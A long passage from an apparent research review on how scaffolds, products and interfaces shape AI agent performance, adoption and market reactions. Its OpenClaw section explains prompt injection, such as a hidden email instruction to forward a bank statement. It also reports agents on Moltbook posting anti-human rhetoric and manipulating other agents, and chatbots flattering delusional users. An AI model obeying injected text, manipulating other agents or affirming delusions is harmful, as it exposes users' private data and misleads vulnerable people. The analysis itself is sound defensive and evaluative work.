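The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, seems to show that they do. GPT-4o's reported scores on a coding benchmark range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey combines figures from different teams and treats two versions of Opus as one. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data contradicted his prediction. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model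 gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

### Whether models or scaffolds matter more

Some researchers argue that scaffolds now matter as much as models. Zhang and colleagues cite another coding benchmark, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. They conclude that leaderboards often credit the model with improvements that come from the software around it.

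Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the cost and accuracy of models in different scaffolds. After allowing for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. In some cases a specialised scaffold was as accurate as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

Dan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their data, differences between models accounted for 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from task difficulty and chance.

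These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. The coding study used three competent general tools for programming. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds made for a particular benchmark with one general scaffold, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. A poor or unsuitable baseline makes scaffolds look important, just as including one much weaker model makes models look important. In the coding study, the weaker model was Inkling. The average scores of the other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were only 0.9 points apart, no more than the effect of changing the scaffold.

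A ranking of models can therefore depend heavily on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds on 22 benchmarks, using a scale where 1 means that the order stays the same. The results ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. Adding more tasks would not make the rankings much more reliable, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only a few scaffolds. Rankings of complete systems, each with a fixed model and scaffold, were far more reliable, at 0.94 or above.

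### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied real use of Claude Code, where people can interrupt the agent, unlike on a benchmark. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

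The increase was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Data on permissions support this. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had probably stopped approving every step and instead watched for problems. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since people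 who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

Turn length is an awkward measure of autonomy because a better model may finish the same work sooner. A new model could therefore let people delegate more work without making turns longer. The longest turns also stopped growing and became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Latent Space then noted a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The steady growth in late 2025 seems to have come more from product updates and how people used the product than from any single model release, though the rebound suggests that new models could still matter.

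### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a better example of new packaging for existing models, because it had no model of its own. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 as a hobby project. Users install it on their own computer or a rented server, connect it to a model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and send it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. OpenClaw can run commands, control a browser and use their accounts, and it remembers earlier conversations.

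OpenClaw attracted little notice until late January 2026. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, cites Steinberger's statement at that time that the project had drawn 2 million visitors in a week and over 100,000 stars on GitHub. The number of stars soon reached about 148,000. A star works like a public bookmark, so it measures interest more than use. The project, originally called Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and was OpenClaw by 30 January.

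Internet scans give a rough idea of how many people installed OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that installations visible on the public internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, by 31 January. Cruz found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Another security company, SecurityScorecard, counted more than 40,000, according to Techzine. Its count later rose to more than 135,000, according to Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

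These figures don't measure the number of users, because the scans miss anyone who kept OpenClaw on a private machine, as the documentation recommends, and one person can run several copies. The totals also depend on the method. Censys searched for pages with the two older names in their titles, so it may have missed the newest installations. Cruz added up every installation that appeared on any day, including those that soon went offline. But the number in his daily scans rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January, which a change in method does not explain.

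The models and the packaging had both been available for about two months, so neither explains the timing. The spread looks more like Bass's model, in which existing users draw in new ones. Online influencers were recommending OpenClaw, and people could see what others had done with it.

Ease of installation doesn't explain OpenClaw's spread well either. Steinberger himself warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and some people bought a small computer just to run it. In the threshold model, they accepted considerable effort because they expected a large benefit. ChatGPT Agent was much easier to start using, but it lost most of its users within months. Once OpenClaw was installed, requests were easy to make because people could send them from an app they already had open.

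Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened on 27 January. Searches for "clawdbot" peaked that day, so Moltbook probably did not start the surge, though it added to the attention. Thousands of agents joined. Censys notes that some posted anti-human rhetoric or tried to manipulate other agents, and that it was unclear how much of this was performance. Models could already write such posts on request, but on Moltbook people could watch them appear in public, from agents that might also have access to their owners' email.

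### Private data, untrusted text and the power to act

OpenClaw's main security problem is that the same agent can read private data, takes in text written by strangers, and can act on the user's behalf. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, someone might send the user an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement. The scaffold puts the email into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which text to follow.

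Removing any one of the three would limit the damage. An agent without access to private files would have no statement to send. If it read only what its owner wrote, it would not see the attacker's line. If it could not send messages or run commands, it might give its owner a misleading answer but could not forward anything. But an assistant needs all three to answer email, so it is hard to remove the danger without also removing what makes the assistant useful.

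Many users also exposed the control panel, the web page where they manage the agent. According to Cruz, this tended to begin during setup, when users choose which connections OpenClaw should accept. People who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere opened it to the internet, ran into a security error and looked for a workaround. They could change a single setting that the documentation reserves for trusted networks, or place a second program in front of OpenClaw. The second program made outside visitors appear to be on the same machine and could remove the need to log in.

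Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw accepts outside connections by default. Censys describes it as accepting only local connections unless the user changes this, while SecurityScorecard, as Techzine reports, found that it listened on all networks. Most of the exposed panels that Censys found still required an access token. But OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password, and versions before the final name change could run without one. When security researchers set up a decoy, the first probes arrived within minutes.

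*Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, argues that OpenClaw amplified existing risks and added no new categories. It found OpenClaw similar to ChatGPT Agent in most respects. Both can be tricked by hidden instructions, leak data and rely on unsafe add-ons. The main differences were that OpenClaw kept a lasting memory and did not require a person to approve important actions. ChatGPT Agent asked before it sent an email and refused to make bank transfers.

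The argument is persuasive about the mechanisms, since attackers had used prompt injection and badly configured servers long before January, but it is less reassuring about the amount of harm. Safeguards built into the ChatGPT Agent product do not carry over when someone connects the model to another scaffold. An agent with lasting memory could also act on a hidden instruction weeks after reading it, and could pass it on to other agents it contacts. Even if these are old risks in combination, someone who had tested the model only in a chat window would have had no reason to look for them.

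Trend Micro sells tools to monitor agents like OpenClaw, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as serious. Its claim that nothing fundamentally new had appeared is more credible because it goes somewhat against that interest.

### Muse and Dots

By autumn 2026, large companies were offering personal agents that people could use without installing or maintaining a server. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. OpenAI, which had tried a hosted browser agent called Operator in 2025, launched its Dots in September for people on its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported.

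A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects, and it can start this work without being asked. As with OpenClaw, some users can reach it through a messaging app, in this case iMessage. With Claude Cowork, Anthropic had also brought agents to people who do not write code.

Meta's ten million Muse accounts are more than twice the 4 million weekly users that ChatGPT Agent had at its peak, but Meta's total includes anyone who set up Muse and never returned. Sora's download figures also looked impressive at first, but that did not last.

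New models came out around the same time as the new products. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, when Dots launched, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about two weeks before subscribers to the cheaper plan gained access. A small improvement at each step can make a large difference over a long task, so some people who would have given up on agents in 2025 may have kept using them because the models were better. Meta's account total doesn't separate the effect of Muse's model from the effect of the company's reach.

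Hosting keeps users from leaving control panels open by mistake, but the combination that made OpenClaw risky remains. A dot with access to an inbox still holds private data, reads messages from strangers and can send replies. OpenAI and Meta can require confirmation before a purchase and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. But a flaw they miss could affect millions of people, most of whom have never had to think about what their agent is allowed to do.

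## Why markets and the public react to products

Claude Cowork mostly repackaged an agent that Anthropic already sold to programmers. Within a month of its launch, investors were selling shares in companies whose work it might replace. A year earlier the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caused a similar shock, although its low training costs had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell. In both cases the capability or claim had been public for some time before the market reacted, but each episode also brought some new information.

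### What Anthropic added to Claude

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets a task, and Claude can read, edit and create files there. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the new product had "the very same foundations" as Claude Code, which programmers had started using for much more than code.

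*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes Cowork as Claude Code in "a less intimidating default interface", with a sandbox that limits which files it can reach. Willison's launch-day screenshots show it running Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. The next version, Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February, after the first steep falls in share prices.

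On 30 January Anthropic added eleven plugins for jobs such as sales, finance, marketing and law. A plugin is a set of files that can combine four things, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*:

- skills, which are written instructions for a type of work;
- connectors, which link Claude to other software and data;
- slash commands, which start a particular task;
- sub-agents, which handle part of a larger job.

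One command in the legal plugin reviews a contract clause by clause, marks each one green, yellow or red, and suggests new wording. Another sorts non-disclosure agreements by how much attention they need from a lawyer. Anthropic's *Legal* warns that licensed attorneys should review all outputs.

The instructions are in ordinary English. Those in Anthropic's *contract review* tell Claude to look for a file of standard negotiating positions for the user's company. If there is none, Claude should offer to help write one or use common commercial standards and label the review accordingly.

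In *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, Goodman quotes Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies, who described the plugin as "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any large language model. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard pointed out that a lawyer could already have built a version with Claude Code. Sharkey and colleagues argue that prompts and connectors can make a system more capable. The ones in this plugin, however, added little that a skilled user could not have set up before.

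### The fall in software shares

*Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (Axios, 2026) covered the release of the plugins, including the legal one, on Friday 30 January. Share prices fell most steeply the following Tuesday. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each lost more than 15%, and the data companies RELX and FactSet each fell at least 10%, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%, according to *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* (Reinicke, Easton and Ren).

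Estimates of the total loss range from $285 billion to about $1 trillion because they cover different companies and different days. Software, financial services and asset management stocks lost $285 billion on 3 February. Singh and Ahmed reported that the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $1 trillion between 28 January and 5 February. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) gives a similar figure for the shares in a software fund over seven days.

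The larger figure includes losses from before the plugins came out. Microsoft, which is part of the index, lost $357 billion in market value on 29 January after reporting record AI spending and slower cloud growth, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). That fall makes up more than a third of the trillion.

Software shares were under pressure for other reasons too. The fund had already dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Only 71% of the S&P 500 software companies that had reported results had beaten revenue expectations, compared with 85% across the technology sector, Reinicke and colleagues found. Singh and Ahmed describe some investors moving out of technology generally and others having to unwind bets made with borrowed money.

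AI contract review was also an established business. Investors had been funding AI products for lawyers for more than two years, and valued one start-up, Harvey, at $5 billion in June 2025. Its rival Legora builds on Claude. Investors therefore already had plenty of evidence that a model could review a contract.

The news was that Anthropic, which supplied models to legal software companies, would now offer a legal plugin itself. Mark Allen, who works in legal operations at the property company Zillow, told Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that some existing products amounted to expensive "glorified prompts". A company that already paid for Claude might stop buying those products. Sheena Ferrari, who formerly led legal operations at Snap, was less sure of the savings because she would have to hire someone to set up the plugin.

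The partial recovery also suggests that investors cared about Anthropic's business plans. On 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with several of the companies whose shares had fallen. The software index rose 1.4%, a day after reaching a 10-month low, according to Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal (2026). Thomson Reuters gained 11%, Goodman reports. Opus 4.6, released since the first fall, had made Claude more capable, but Anthropic now looked more like a partner and less like a competitor.

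The rebound was small compared with the losses. The index had fallen 25% between Cowork's launch and 23 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

### DeepSeek's delayed shock

The timeline is clearer for DeepSeek, although the model changed during it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the dates of the papers and the market reaction, and Jiang reports when the app reached the US App Store.

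| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model puts the cost of training at $5.576 million |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek's free app appears in the US App Store |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model, with open weights |
| 24 to 27 January | Technology shares fall, mainly those of companies that supply AI computing |
| 27 January | The app is at the top of Apple's US chart, and Nvidia's shares close 17% down |

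Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value that day, the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if a leading model could be trained so cheaply, AI companies would need far fewer chips than analysts had forecast. The $5.576 million figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's cost claims. But the figure had already been public for a month when the stock fell.

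The delay shows that publishing a fact is not enough to make the market act on it, but not that the app caused the fall. The app was already free and ran on V3 when DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 15 January. Downloads soared only after DeepSeek released R1 and offered it in the app for free. The model had improved while the app and its price stayed much the same, which is closer to the reverse of a packaging change.

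R1 alone did not move the market immediately either. Taboga attributes the delay to the time adoption data and outside analyses took to circulate. The app's ranking, those analyses and the press coverage arrived within a few days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. People using the app could judge the quality of its answers but not what the model had cost to train. The app's popularity may have made the claim about quality more believable, and so made the cost figure more alarming.

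Investors reacted much faster to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, than they had to DeepSeek. Shares fell almost at once, and those of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1% between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July. Investors now had DeepSeek as a precedent and may have been watching for the next such release. But semiconductor shares fell more widely and conflict between the US and Iran resumed in the same days, so Taboga does not attribute the falls in either episode to the model alone.

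### Why a product gets more attention than a model

People can judge a product from their own experience. A score on a mathematics benchmark means little to someone who does not know the test, but anyone can ask a chatbot about a subject they understand. DeepSeek's R1 also displayed its reasoning, which was unusual at the time. Direct experience helps explain the popularity of DeepSeek's app and ChatGPT's reception. It explains less about the fall in software shares, because investors could sell Thomson Reuters after reading Anthropic's four-paragraph announcement, without trying Cowork on a contract.

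For Cowork, it probably mattered more that the plugins identified who might be affected. A general improvement in reasoning could help or harm almost any company, whereas a legal plugin points to companies that sell legal software. Several other announcements in early 2026 preceded falls in the industries they concerned:

- Video-game shares fell in late January as Google's parent company, Alphabet, began releasing Project Genie, which creates interactive worlds from prompts.
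- Shares in security software fell after Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security on 20 February.
- IBM had its biggest one-day fall in more than 25 years on 23 February, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could modernise a programming language used on IBM's systems.

A new model can have the same effect if its developer promotes it for a particular industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, reports that FactSet's shares fell 10% after Anthropic promoted Opus 4.6 for financial research. This pattern may look stronger than it is, because reporters look for an announcement to explain a fall in share prices and rarely write about announcements that didn't affect them.

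*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tests this more systematically, with 31 companies. Around 24 February, trading volume rose to roughly twice its normal level both for companies that service old computer systems and for a comparison group of software and infrastructure companies. But the sharpest price falls were concentrated among the companies whose revenue was most directly at risk. Investors seem to have paid attention to both groups while distinguishing between them. The study is exploratory, and some of its groups have only seven or eight companies.

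People also react to one another. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices create "negative momentum, and then other people sell". This resembles the chain reaction in Granovetter's riot example. An app-store ranking works similarly because it shows everyone how many others are trying the product.

This could explain how a fall spreads to companies with little direct connection to the product, but not why it starts. One trigger in February involved no new technology. The software index reached its low on the 23rd after the investment research firm Citrini Research described a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment to 10.2% in 2028.

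*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) models interest in DeepSeek among users of the social network Bluesky as an infection that passes between people who follow one another and eventually fades. Specialists noticed DeepSeek's R1 model immediately, while wider public attention peaked about a week later. But the paper takes the date of that peak from app rankings, share prices and press coverage, so its data does not independently confirm the delay.

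Surveys could show whether the public learned about a capability from the product or already knew about it. No published survey seems to have used the same questions before and after either launch. A useful one would measure both whether people thought AI could review a contract and whether they had heard of Claude, because someone can learn a product's name without learning anything new about what AI can do.

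### Late recognition or overreaction

Some investors thought the February falls were overdue. "I don't think it is an overreaction," said Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage Jonestrading. After two years of predictions, he said, people had seen "signs of it in practice". Later use gives this view some support. By May, legal professionals had become Cowork's most engaged users among knowledge workers, according to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), though Anthropic was promoting more legal products at the time.

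Others thought investors were panicking. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush doubted that large companies would abandon their suppliers, and ServiceNow and Salesforce had not reported losing customers to AI. By 6 October, software shares were reaching new highs for the year as expected earnings rose, and several analysts told investors that the fears were largely overstated, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*.

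The recovery does not prove that the original fall was irrational. Suppose a company faces some chance that AI will halve its future profits, and investors raise their estimate of that chance from 10% to 40%. The company's expected value falls from 95% to 80% of what it would be without the threat. That is a drop of about 16%, close to what Thomson Reuters lost on 3 February, yet investors in this example still think the company will probably escape harm. If good results later lower their estimate, the shares recover.

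Some evidence suggests that markets overreact to bad news in general. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) cites Tetlock (2007), which found that pessimistic media coverage predicts falling prices that later recover. An eight-month recovery accompanied by better earnings is not a clean example of this pattern. The overall index also cannot show whether the companies that fell furthest, such as LegalZoom, regained their losses.

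Investors were right that DeepSeek was a strong competitor but wrong to expect demand for chips to fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the period ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and reasoning models and agents needed more computing for each task. In both episodes, the capability was real, but it was much harder to predict which companies would lose money because of it.

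### The case for gradual public release

If people learn about AI mainly from products, that is an argument for releasing them early and in small steps. Users can find out what a system does while it is still limited, and companies, workers and governments have time to adapt before a more capable version arrives. Developers also learn about uses they did not expect. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. Anthropic gave a narrower reason for releasing Cowork early, which was to "learn what people use it for" and how to improve it.

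Holding a product back can also leave knowledge of what AI can do unevenly spread. Before Cowork, programmers could already see what Claude Code did with ordinary office work, while most office workers could not. Delaying Cowork would have prolonged that gap without making the model less capable.

But a gradual release does not guarantee a gradual reaction. Anthropic opened Cowork to its most expensive plans first, to $20 subscribers four days later and to businesses a week after that. The market still fell sharply in early February, after an update that Anthropic had presented as fairly minor. People may ignore several small steps and then respond to all of them at once. They may also learn the wrong lesson, as investors did when they concluded that DeepSeek would reduce demand for chips.

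Early users also take on some of the risk of this learning. Anthropic warned that hidden instructions in web content could mislead Cowork, and its help page advised people to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. Grok's image editing showed that a product can also harm people who never chose to use it. The case for early release is therefore stronger when mistakes are small and the developer can withdraw the product. Anthropic could switch Cowork off, but DeepSeek could not recall R1's weights once people had downloaded them.

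## Experiments that keep the model and change the interface

Companies usually change several things at once when they launch a product, so the histories of ChatGPT, Grok and Cowork don't isolate the effect of the interface. Researchers have come closer by sending the same questions to a model through different channels, or by giving similar people different versions of a chatbot. Like the comparisons of agent scaffolds, these studies find that the software around a model matters. But the effects differ in direction, and few of the studies kept everything except the interface constant.

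### The same questions through a chat page and an API

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested whether ChatGPT's web page gives the same answers as OpenAI's API. They compared GPT-5.3 Instant, then the web page's default for logged-out users, with the API model that OpenAI lists as its counterpart. Their 401 multiple-choice questions came from BBQ, a public test for social stereotypes in a model's answers, and SafetyBench, a public test covering seven areas of safety. They asked every question three times through each interface with web search, then three times without it, and collected 4,812 answers within a week.

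The table shows how often the answers were correct, and for what share of questions the three attempts did not all agree.

| | BBQ: correct | BBQ: attempts disagreed | SafetyBench: correct | SafetyBench: attempts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9% | 13.1% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Chat page, no search | 79.1% | 14.7% | 85.9% | 12.3% |
| API, search | 77.8% | 19.2% | 80.6% | 12.8% |
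| Chat page, search | 75.9% | 21.2% | 84.4% | 8.4% |

Without search, the chat page was slightly less accurate than the API on both tests, though the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Search reduced accuracy in every comparison. It hurt the API most on SafetyBench, where the chat page was then more accurate. An evaluator who tested only the API on SafetyBench would therefore have overestimated the chat page's accuracy without search and underestimated it with search.

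A model's answers vary somewhat by chance, so some disagreement between the two channels is normal. On BBQ without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time when both came from the API, 10% when both came from chat, and 13% when one came from each. The channel made a difference, but most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway.

The cited sources differed far more than the answers. When search was on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the API's and the chat page's answers. Some of this difference may be chance, because the figure doesn't separate differences between channels from differences between attempts. Chat answers also included more explanation. On SafetyBench without search, 39% of API answers gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of chat answers.

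The audit produced only six refusals, on four BBQ questions, and most of these questions received an answer on another attempt. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That worry is reasonable, but six refusals are too few to compare the two channels, and these were test questions about stereotypes rather than requests for dangerous help.

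The audit deliberately compared each channel as customers find it. The chat page comes with OpenAI's own instructions to the model, its moderation and its search software, and the results do not show which of these changed the answers. The results also cover only one company's model in a single week.

### Longer conversations

The differences were much larger in an earlier study of long conversations, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). A separate model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, while software sent similar conversations through the API. The study included 56 conversations of 20 turns each, split equally between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and between the two channels. Graders scored harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting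 outside help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved worse in the chat interface. It did better than GPT-4o in both channels, but testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

The two channels may not have used the same weights. Kirgis and colleagues relied on OpenAI's documentation to establish that they did, and another of their results gives reason to doubt it. In an earlier test with the same opening prompts, in August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the API model with the same name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. If OpenAI could change the model without announcing it, different model versions may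 also explain some of the gap between chat and API.

The sample was also small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel. Two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 between their overall scores. The study is good evidence that API tests can mislead, but its exact ratios could easily change with more conversations.

### Medical advice with and without a person

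Unlike the two audits, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) involved real users. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

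When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

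In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average. About 26 percentage points of the fall from 94.9% therefore occurred because the model never suggested a relevant condition. At least another 34 points occurred because the model suggested one but the participant's final answer didn't include it.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Good suggestions often appeared among several others. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants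 were not much better at picking out the right ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. The gap there was about 12 points.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models scored above 80% in several cases where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the participants. These simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

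In capability overhang terms, the models could do much of the task, but the participants could not get them to do it. The trial does not establish that the chat interface was the only cause. Every participant who used a model had a similar chat interface, so the trial did not test whether a different one, such as a form with questions about each symptom in turn, would have worked better. The models working alone also had an advantage because they received a complete account written by doctors.

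*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this advantage the "preformulation gap". A doctor's interview turns a patient's story into an orderly case, but most tests of medical AI begin after that work is done. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the important questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. A model that did this well might close some of the gap without any change to the chat box.

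Even when a model is tested alone, the test format acts as a kind of interface. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined an earlier finding that AI systems underestimate how urgently people need care. It compared formal test prompts with messages written as a patient might write them, and let the models answer freely instead of choosing a letter. The measured failures depended partly on the format. The gap between a model's score alone and its users' score therefore also depends partly on how the model was tested.

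Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were acting out written scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms. The models are also now old, because the data were collected between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but they may also widen the gap if their medical knowledge has improved faster than people's ability to use it.

### Novices on difficult technical tasks

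Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help beginners with demanding biology work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult written and computer-based problems. Novices with access to language models were far more accurate than those with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as in the medical study.

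*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial of hands-on laboratory work with 153 novices. Few people in either group completed the work, and access to models did not significantly change how many did. People with access tended to get further, which suggests a modest benefit, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

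The tasks themselves probably explain much of the difference. A written problem only requires the right answer, while laboratory work also takes physical skill, which is hard to teach through a text box. Both studies used models from 2025, and neither compared interfaces. They show that access to the same kind of model can help a great deal with one task and very little with another, so the effect of easier access will also depend on the task.

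### Text and voice over four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation topic. The final sample included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

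People used the voice versions for longer, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 for text. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the time spent on text conversations.

In the main results, which allow for time spent with the chatbot, the voice groups finished slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a five-point scale. Compulsive or excessive use was slightly lower as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they socialised.

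These effects are small. People's loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, about 20 times the difference between voice and text. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who used the chatbot longer. With the neutral voice, longer use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than it was with text.

The result depends on the analysis too. Fang and colleagues also ran a model that used every week's measurements instead of comparing only the start and the end, and they found no significant effect of voice. Adjusting for time spent is also a problem, because voice itself seems to have led people to talk longer. Longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence, so the adjustment may make voice look better than it would in a real product.

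The trial does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, but every participant had a chatbot, so the season or some other outside change could have caused the drop.

The researchers also gave each voice its own written instructions, so the voice versions differed from text in more than sound. An automated classifier judged 47% of text replies to be empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The trial therefore compared three products built on the same model, much as a company creates a new product when it adds a voice mode. It cannot isolate the effect of the voice alone.

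### Taking account of the user

An answer that is safe for most people may be dangerous for some. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a description of a particular person. Health and finance professionals had written the descriptions, which ranged from people with few difficulties to people with several, such as debt, illness and isolation.

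The same answers that scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. They scored 5 to 6 for people with few difficulties, so the generic rating was if anything too cautious for them. A company that moves a model from a developer tool to a public app could therefore change how safe its answers are by changing who reads them.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added up to five personal facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts that ordinary users said they would mention or the ones that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap. This suggests that a short sign-up form would help less than a designer might hope, although nobody tested one.

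A single AI model assigned all these scores. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions on trial examples but did not check its ratings against human experts on a large scale. The two-point drop shows that people's circumstances had a considerable effect on the ratings, but it does not measure how many people would be harmed.

### Warnings inside the chat window

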